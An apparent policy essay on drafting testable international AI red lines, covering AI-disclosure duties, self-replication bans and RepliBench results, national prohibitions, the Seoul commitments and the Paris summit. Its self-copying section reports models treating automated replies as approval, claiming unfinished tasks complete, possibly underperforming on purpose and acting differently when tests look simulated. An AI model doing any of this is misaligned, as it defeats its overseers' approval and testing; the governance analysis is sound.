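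The word "deceive" causes more trouble. Emma might claim to be human, deny being a machine when asked, or never mention it. If the rule forbids deception, an examiner has to prove what the customer believed, and the shop will reply that everybody knows about telephone assistants by now. An examiner can check a rule that requires an announcement just by listening to the recording. The EU took this route in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has required companies since 2 August 2026 to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

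The rule also has to cover several ordinary situations. A novelist who asks a chatbot to play a detective already knows what she is talking to. Someone who receives a letter that a clerk drafted with AI and signed is still dealing with the clerk. When a call passes from a human to software halfway through, the customer needs to be told at the handover, because an announcement at the start would have been false. Article 50 makes an exception where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person that they are dealing with AI, and another for systems that the law authorises for detecting crime. A red line meant to hold in all circumstances could not include the second exception, which lets governments deceive people in some cases.

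A rule that followed from these choices might read:

> A business that lets an AI system talk with the public must tell each person that they are talking to an AI, in the language of the conversation, at the start and whenever the system takes over from a human. A developer must ensure that its system does not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, whatever instructions a business gives the system.

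The two sentences need different kinds of test. The announcement can be a fixed recording or a label on the screen, so a single call without it proves a breach. The honest answer comes from a language model, whose replies vary from one conversation to the next. An examiner might place a hundred calls, some in a second language and some after a long chat, and ask each time whether she is talking to a person. Even if Emma answers honestly every time, the examiner cannot exclude a failure rate of about 3 per cent, because a system with that rate would still have a nearly 5 per cent chance of passing all hundred calls. Over a million such calls, it would give 30,000 false answers. The drafters would have to decide how many calls an examiner must make and how many failures the rule allows, and no finite test can confirm that a system never fails.

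A consumer-protection authority could judge all this with its existing powers. The testable rule would not stop a fraudster who clones a voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, since he will make no announcement and nobody can test his system until the police find him. Most supporters of the red line presumably have him in mind. The rule binds businesses that the authority can locate, and leaves him to the law on fraud.

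The rewritten rule no longer looks much like a red line either, because it is a duty to inform. The National Law Review's guide places the EU's version in the "limited risk" category, two levels below the prohibitions. According to Jarovsky, failing to mark AI-generated content, which breaches a duty in the same article, carries a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, less than half the figure for Article 5. The campaign treats as universally unacceptable something that the EU regulates much as it regulates unlabelled AI content.

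### "AI must not copy itself without permission"

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. Cloud services routinely run extra copies of a model when demand rises, and AI agents delegate work to helper agents that run on the same model. Nobody proposes to forbid either practice. The danger is a copy running where its operator cannot see it or switch it off, so a rule could define copying as putting the weights, or a working equivalent, on a computer the operator does not control.

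The IDAIS Beijing red line is broader than the Global Call's example because it also covers creating an equally capable new system. It might therefore apply to a model that does much of the work of training its successor. It requires human help as well as approval, while the Global Call's example requires only "explicit human authorization".

Either way, the rule has to define permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model asked for approval and sometimes treated an automated reply as a yes. A careful drafter would therefore require a named person to approve the specific copy beforehand, on record, and state that silence and automatic replies do not count as approval.

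Even after drafters define "copy" and "permission", they can ban the ability to copy, attempts to copy or successful copying, and each choice produces a different rule.

#### Banning the ability

The Global Call's example, like the Beijing line, concerns what a system is able to do. It forbids companies to develop or release a system that could copy itself without approval. This approach is attractive mainly because an examiner can test for the ability before anything has gone wrong.

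AISI's *RepliBench* already tests for self-copying, which it breaks down into four general skills: obtaining the model's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running there. Its 20 evaluations contain 65 tasks, which the institute runs in closed environments with simulated versions of outside services. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. On these, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

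The tasks are simplified, so these results do not mean that the models could copy themselves across the internet in six attempts out of ten. AISI considered the models "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anybody noticing. They did well at early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and badly at later ones, installing themselves and staying in place. The UK government likewise cautioned in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use".

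A score on separate skills is hard to turn into a legal limit. Suppose a system had a 60 per cent chance at each of the four skills and the chances were independent. It would manage all four in a row about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). If it could try ten times, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 75 per cent. The same score could therefore mean that the system probably can't do it or probably can, depending on how many tries the rule allows. When AISI first published RepliBench, it reported that the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions.

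AISI writes, "If models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate", but it does not claim that a model which performs them all can replicate autonomously. Failing the tests is therefore fairly good evidence that a system has not crossed the red line. A system that passes should be investigated further, but the result would be weak grounds for a ban.

A finding that a system cannot do something is reassuring only if the system tried. Some models in AISI's tests claimed to have finished tasks on which they had taken no action, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and then refused to continue. An examiner could easily record either as inability. Researchers have also shown that models can underperform on purpose when instructed to, although AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no sign of a model planning to do this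 unprompted. Results also depend on the instructions and tools that examiners supply. In AISI's separate tests of hacking skill, improving these raised one model's score by nearly 10 percentage points. A rule on ability would have to specify the tools, the number of tries and the effort that examiners put in, or two laboratories could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

These figures are more than a year old. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models had completed the whole copying process in simplified tests from which it had removed some security steps, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Anthropic also warned that small models might manage it without help by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. GLM-5.2 comes from Z.ai, the Chinese developer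 that signed the Global Call. On this evidence, which comes from a competitor, a company that supports the red line might be close to breaking a strict ban on the ability. The Beijing scientists had wanted methods for testing their lines in place before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed", and for this line little time seems to be left.

#### Banning the attempt

A ban on attempts would let a system have the ability as long as it never tries to use it without approval. This is closer to what most people mean by the slogan, and it would leave today's models on the market. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

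The developer would still be responsible, but the evidence would come from logs of what the system did, and drafters would have to define when an attempt begins. In burglary law, buying a crowbar is usually preparation, while forcing the window is an attempt. Renting a server is a normal task for an AI agent, but moving its own weights there is not, so a rule could treat that move as the moment of breach. A rule that also covered planning would depend on the system's written reasoning, which may be an incomplete record of what led to the act.

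Tests for attempts also have to differ from tests for ability. AISI's evaluations instruct the model to do the task, and a system that copies itself because the examiner told it to arguably has permission. To find unprompted attempts, examiners must give the system some other job, leave it an opportunity to copy itself, and wait. Like the examiner who calls Emma, they will miss rare behaviour, because a thousand clean runs cannot rule out a rate of about 3 in 1,000. A system may also behave differently if it detects the simulation, which AISI gave as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra tests.

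#### Banning the success

If only a completed copy counts, the evidence is simple. Someone finds the model running on a machine where nobody authorised it and compares its weights with the original. A court can then decide the case without having to assess intention or ability.

By then the damage may be under way. Anthropic warned that self-copying models would be hard to shut down because they have no central off switch. The rule would also need to specify who is responsible when a user downloads a model, changes it and loses control of it. A ban on successful self-copying is worth having as a basis for liability, but on its own it would not serve the main purpose of a red line, which is prevention.

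#### Borrowing the EU's wording

Article 5's test for image generators suggests a compromise. A developer would break the rule if unapproved copying were a foreseeable and reproducible result of using its system without significant modification and its safeguards did not reliably prevent it. The ability to copy would then trigger a duty to have safeguards, much as it does under the companies' own thresholds, and examiners would test both the ability and the safeguards.

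The compromise works better for models that stay on their developer's servers than for those that anyone can download. AISI reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloadable model's trained refusals, and that a user can also disable monitoring. If drafters count removing the refusals as "significant technical modification", a developer complies by releasing a model that refuses, even though users can easily undo this. If they do not, hardly any capable downloadable model could comply. Negotiators from countries whose companies publish their models would quickly notice this problem, and better drafting cannot remove the need to choose between the two definitions.

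### What national rules already prohibit

Negotiators rarely write treaty language from scratch if they can copy it from national law. In the August working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether there is anything to copy. They define middle powers as places without a frontier developer of their own that still matter as markets or rule-makers. They chose the EU and 19 countries and other territories, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

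Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026 and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They recorded each relevant provision separately, with its legal force and the party it binds. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers studied only the written rules and did not examine whether anyone obeys them. They left out defence, national security and companies' voluntary promises. They also used AI models to extract much of the information and relied on AI-assisted translation for four languages.

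One of the paper's five authors works at The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call, and the campaign's two lead organisers are named in the acknowledgements. The paper's main conclusion is that national practice largely cannot provide the basis for an international agreement on red lines. These ties make that conclusion more credible, because it is awkward for the campaign.

Of the 127 prohibitions the researchers found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Yet the international debate is largely about capabilities. Schwab and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the Global Call as built around capability categories, since six of its ten examples concern uses, but the description fits the Beijing list well.

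The existing rules are also weak on several of the five points a testable rule needs. No prohibition in the study sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 per cent do not specify who would detect a breach. The proportion is higher among absolute bans, the kind most like a red line, where 27 of 39 name no means of detection. Of the 52 definitions of general-purpose AI that the researchers collected, half describe a model and only four clearly describe a system built on one. For many of the others, it is unclear whether the duty falls on the developer or on the business using the product. Most of the provisions that call for testing name a kind of test but do not define a failing result. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

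Existing rules offer little to borrow for a red line on self-copying. Self-copying falls under loss of control, and the paper describes four approaches to that subject, which share no threshold or trigger. Ethics guidance in the Emirates rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and about kill switches. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for developers commits signatories not to proceed when the risk is too high.

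Measured against the six domains of risk that emerged from the campaign's workshops, national practice is very uneven:

| Domain | Prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Mass manipulation | Well covered, notably in the EU, Brazil, Britain and Taiwan |
| Children's safety | Well covered in the same places, often through existing criminal or online-safety law |
| Loss of control | Some, but nearly three-quarters are in Emirati texts |
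| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | None |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Not counted, because the study leaves out defence |

The domains with the gravest possible harm therefore have the least legal backing. This is partly because the study counts only provisions aimed at general-purpose AI or at harms specific to it. It leaves out the laws that make it a crime in most countries to build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, with or without a chatbot's help. The missing provisions are duties on the developer whose model gave the help. The sample also excludes the United States and China, and countries without frontier developers have had less reason to regulate what a model can do. So the result is a better guide to the governments likely to form a coalition of the willing than to the two whose consent matters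 most.

Only 43 per cent of the 127 prohibitions fall within the campaign's six domains. Eight of the Article 5 bans fall outside them, including those on scraping facial images and live biometric identification. The campaign names mass surveillance as a possible red line, but its workshops did not settle on it as a shared domain, perhaps because governments are the main customers for surveillance. Negotiators who began with the six domains would leave out the largest group of binding AI prohibitions in the study, which already specify offenders, exceptions and fines.

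## Promises made before Paris: UNESCO, Bletchley and Seoul

Negotiators who find little to copy in national law can turn to the promises that governments and companies made before the Paris summit of February 2025. All of them were voluntary. In 2021 UNESCO's members adopted the bluntest prohibition, and in 2024 companies made the most detailed commitments in Seoul.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts in 2020 to draft the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Diplomats then negotiated over the draft, and all 193 member states adopted the result in November 2021. Most of it is principles and policy advice, but one sentence has the form of a red line: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes."

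The Recommendation defines neither practice, and China adopted it along with the other members. UNESCO's rules require members to submit a recommendation to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but there is no penalty for doing nothing. The follow-up has mostly been "readiness assessments", in which dozens of governments review their own laws and institutions with UNESCO's help.

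The EU has since banned social scoring, but UNESCO deserves little credit for that, because the European Commission proposed the ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again on 31 December 2026, the same day as the Global Call's deadline.

### The Bletchley Declaration

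Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It had settled the wording of the Bletchley Declaration with other governments beforehand and released it on the first day. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed it, including the United States and China. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, and meet again.

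The Bletchley Declaration does not ban any AI system or use. It sets no thresholds, does not require governments to test models, and does not cover military AI. It only encourages developers to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration was probably kept vague so that both the United States and China would sign it.

The signatories kept these modest promises. They met again in Seoul six months later. Yoshua Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, and an interim version came out in time for that meeting.

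On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, made a firmer agreement with several leading developers that governments would test new models before release. By April 2024 three of the four developers concerned had reportedly not given the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### What ministers undertook in Seoul

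Britain and South Korea co-chaired the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Before Paris, governments came closest to agreeing on capability thresholds in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). The EU and 27 countries joined it: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the statement (MLex, 2024).

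The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. The first is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. The second is a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for example through deception or through "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". This is very close to the self-replication line that the Beijing scientists had proposed two months earlier, so by May 2024 a large group of governments had at least named the same danger. The ministers did not list cyberattacks, which the Bletchley signatories had singled out, as a severe risk.

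On thresholds, the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the points at which risks would become severe "absent appropriate mitigations". Their ambition was to develop proposals "for consideration" before the summit in France. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the British government said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That summary is generous, because the ministers had promised only to try to have proposals ready, and nobody had promised to accept them.

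Even if the shared thresholds had fully succeeded, they would have been a trigger for precautions rather than a prohibition, because the wording lets a developer add safeguards and continue. Governments abandoned the thresholds in Paris.

### What the companies promised

On the summit's first day, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. The heads of government only "note"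 the commitments in their own declaration at the AI Seoul Summit (2024).

The idea came from the industry. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), spread the practice to other developers and added a deadline. AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies. Each company promised to:

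- assess the risks of its frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- describe how it would keep risks below the thresholds, and what it would do if a model reached one;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risks below the thresholds;
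- assign people and resources to the task, and report publicly on how it carried out the promises;
- publish a safety framework covering all this before the summit in France.

The fourth promise is close to a red line, since a company that could not make a model safe would have to stop work on it. But each company sets its own thresholds. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and its thresholds should align with international agreements that government has joined. In May 2024, no international agreement set any such threshold.

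The preamble also lets the companies change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" in future, as long as they explain the changes publicly. Those paragraphs include the promise not to develop, in paragraph IV, so a company can revise even that by posting an update with its reasons.

### Who kept the deadline

A few days after the Paris summit, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) graded all sixteen original signatories. It judged that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six that fell short. ITU took these figures from The Midas Project's tracker, so they don't independently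 confirm the group's judgment.

Six of the original sixteen signatories had no framework for severe risks when METR compiled its list of published policies. They were Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. These are presumably the six that ITU counts as falling short. If so, about ten of the sixteen had published a framework by the deadline, including one that xAI had labelled a draft. A later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which added Nvidia, counted twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

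The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine leading developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June, found that Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul, still had no published framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, the two companies in the index that never signed, had none either.

| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published by June 2026? | Grade for safety frameworks |
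|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |

The graders gave the same mark to Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Their standards are strict, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models, because customers who adapt those models can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a reasonable objection to the grade, but it does not explain why Mistral, which promised in May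 2024 to publish a framework, had not done so two years later.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework was the easier part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study from SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, examined what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. It scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

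The researchers acknowledge that a three-year-old practice is bound to score low when compared with nuclear engineering. They therefore also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best real company on each criterion. It would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting what a competitor has already put in writing.

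The Seoul signatories had said it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the frameworks do badly on this. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it will accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most of the companies write that they "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and they often do not identify who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The study covers only what companies have written down, so the scores could leave out good practice that nobody documented or reflect good policies that staff ignore.

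### Anthropic drops its pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under this policy the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. No other large developer had offered as clear a version of the Seoul promise.

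Anthropic withdrew that pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The new policy centres on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, and includes an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as arguing that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe what remains as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

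Anthropic's change conflicts with one part of the Seoul commitments but is allowed by another. Companies had promised to stop whenever they could not keep risks below their thresholds, and Anthropic might now carry on if a rival is ahead. But the preamble requires only that a company announce such a change and give its reasons, which Anthropic did. The British and South Korean governments, which had announced the pledge, kept no power to refuse an amendment.

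The argument about competitors is serious, since they might have carried on with fewer precautions. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge, and the case for an unconditional promise was always that it would hold even when it became hard to keep.

The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The index describes statements by Anthropic and OpenAI endorsing the option of a pause if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that all can verify. Neither company had specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

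### OpenAI reaches its highest cyber threshold

OpenAI's threshold took effect but did not stop the release of GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels for dangerous hacking ability, "high" and "critical". OpenAI first treated a new model as "high" in February 2026, as a precaution. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out the critical level for Astra, then unreleased, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet tightened controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers.

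The threshold shaped how OpenAI released the model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests and that only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This is how the framework is supposed to work. OpenAI judged that its safeguards met the critical standard.

The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the standard and then decided that its own product met it. According to the index, OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such decisions. AISI also tested Astra but has no power to block a release. The September decision may have been sound, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for it.

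### What a voluntary threshold constrains

A threshold that a company sets for itself can change how the company acts, as the restrictions on Astra show. It tells staff when to run which tests, and it gives safety staff a written rule to cite when colleagues want to launch. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders see when the company weakens it. Journalists could report in February that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause because the earlier text was public.

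It does little to set the level of danger at which a duty begins. Suppose one company sets its top cyber threshold at a model that can break into well-defended systems unaided, and another at a model likely to cause a certain sum in damage. The same model could cross the first threshold and not the second, so one company could truthfully report a breach while the other truthfully reported none. The ministers' shared thresholds would have removed this problem, so their disappearance mattered more than the cautious wording of the Seoul statement suggests.

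A company's threshold also does not apply to its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the same weakness across the industry, where a developer need not follow its own framework strictly if its rivals are less careful. If every company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful developer can lower the standards of the rest, even if it never signed a commitment.

Governments may not learn that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body. State laws in the United States fill part of this gap. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. According to the index's summary, both laws define these incidents as events that have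 already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls. The summary does not include test results above a company's own threshold.

Legislators have also begun to give the frameworks some legal force. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for violating it, although Stelling and colleagues caution that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty turns a voluntary promise into a duty, at least on paper, but it also rewards companies that promise less. A court could recognise a violation if a company had undertaken to pause at a stated test score, but hardly if it had said only that it "may consider" a pause. A developer can also rewrite its framework before it becomes inconvenient, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons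 within 30 days.

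## The Paris summit of February 2025 and why two governments did not sign

When the AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, two tasks from the Seoul summit were unfinished: the ministers' shared risk thresholds and the companies' safety frameworks. The thresholds never appeared. About ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework, but none presented one at the event, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They presented new products instead.

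### France's agenda

France replaced the word "safety" in the summit's name with "action", by which it mostly meant getting people and businesses to use AI. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists the final statement's five themes as public-interest AI (data, models and tools that governments and foundations support as public goods), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The dangers that had been the focus of the Bletchley and Seoul summits were now part of one of these themes.

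Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from 30 countries, but France admitted more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state. In January the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) had promised that companies of all sizes, academics, non-governmental organisations and artists would take part. India co-chaired the summit and sent its prime minister, Narendra Modi. Vance represented the United States and Ursula von der Leyen the European Commission. CSIS thinks the summit's size made agreement much harder but suited France's aim of attracting investment.

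On that measure the summit was a success. France announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the next few years. Von der Leyen added €50 billion of European money to a private pledge of €150 billion. Emmanuel Macron promoted French nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug baby, plug". He had not given up on regulation, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him telling the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward". But when he described the European approach to AI, he talked about intellectual property, creativity and the protection of children, and left out safety and fundamental rights, which the EU had emphasised since 2020.

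Some of the preparatory work did deal with rules. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier describe a working group they chaired for India and France. Over seven months, 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations mapped the fields of AI governance, including safety frameworks. This map might have shown negotiators where common rules were possible, but little of it appears in what the leaders signed.

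### What the signatories agreed to

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a political declaration of about two pages. It is a different text from the Paris Call for AI Security, for which France gathered signatures in autumn 2026. A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI, so it does not touch autonomous weapons or nuclear command. Its six numbered paragraphs contain the following:

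1. The participants describe themselves as having "identified priorities and launched concrete actions" for the public interest and for narrowing the digital divide between countries. They favour open AI models, within the limits of each country's own rules.
2. They praise the summit's inclusive approach, which they expect to make AI ethical, safe and respectful of human rights, and they stress the need to help developing countries build AI capacities of their own.
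3. They acknowledge earlier initiatives, including UNESCO's recommendation, and set six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; good effects on work; environmental sustainability; and international cooperation. They then list three practical steps. Nine countries have founded a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. An observatory with the International Energy Agency will study AI's use of energy. A network of further observatories will study its effects on jobs.
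4. They recognise the need for dialogue on governance and for "a global reflection" on matters from safety to gender equality and linguistic diversity. They reaffirm their commitment to start the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel.
5. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning roughly the reliability of what people read and see, and to continue work on transparency.
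6. They look forward to other meetings, such as a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum in Thailand, where they will follow up on their commitments.

The statement prohibits nothing. The signatories acknowledge the UNESCO recommendation but do not repeat its sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance. They also set no threshold, and the fifth paragraph, where one would belong, does not mention the proposals that the ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring to Paris. The risks the signatories promise to address there are very different from the biological weapons and loss of control that the ministers had called severe.

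The statement also sets no deadline, unless one counts the meeting dates in its last paragraph, and does not require governments to report on what they have done. Its firmest promise is to start the UN dialogue. Governments kept that promise when the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, but they had already made it in the Global Digital Compact the year before Paris.

The leaders had little chance to strengthen the text once they arrived. All the EU's governments had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), which calls it an "NBI", presumably a non-binding instrument. A draft circulated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is nearly identical to the final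 version, but one sentence changed. In the draft, the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", which must refer to the working group's seven months of effort. In the final text, they "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other forums. Somebody evidently objected to mentioning the mapping, even though neither version was binding.

### How many signed

Reports give the number of signatories as 58, 60, 61 or 64. The most useful list is on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Its 60 entries are 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Several reports, including the BBC's, described all 60 as countries. MLex gave the correct breakdown on the day.

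The French presidency's own list has 73 names. It includes 57 countries, with Estonia listed twice and Cambodia missing. The other names are UN bodies, other international organisations, research institutes, advocacy groups and one company, Hugging Face. The figure of 61 also comes from the presidency, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025), published the day after the summit. CSIS describes the 61 as "countries and regional blocs", while AL24 News counts them all as countries. The list was probably still changing as governments joined and officials corrected it. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a figure of 64, which apparently includes some of the organisations.

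Whether the total was 60 or 61 matters less than who signed. Twenty-seven of the 58 countries on the Canadian list are EU members, which the EU's own signature would have covered anyway. Only five of them had separately joined the ministers' statement at Seoul. The number of non-EU countries rose from 22 at Seoul to 31 in Paris. China was the most important addition, and the number of African signatories rose from three to seven.

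Six countries that had joined the Seoul statement are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Only the American and British absences attracted much attention.

### Vance's speech and the American refusal

Reuters noted that the United States gave no reason on the day. An unnamed White House official later told NPR that signing would have been "inappropriate" before the administration had written its own AI action plan (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*). CSIS mentions reports of a more substantial complaint, that the text focused too much on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That complaint would be a reason never to sign, not just to delay until the plan was written.

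Most accounts look for the explanation in Vance's speech, although he never mentioned the statement. He opened with "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, and the United States wanted to be everyone's preferred partner; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and it should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

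Vance objected to two EU laws. He said the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the data-protection law, burdened small firms with legal costs. He also warned that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He didn't name China, but its government was about to sign the statement, and an American signature would have appeared alongside China's.

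Vance said in his speech that the loudest demands for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom a safety rule benefits. This suspicion is reasonable for licences and reporting duties, which large firms can afford more easily than start-ups. It is weaker for red lines, which ban an activity for every firm, although the cost of proving compliance could still favour the largest.

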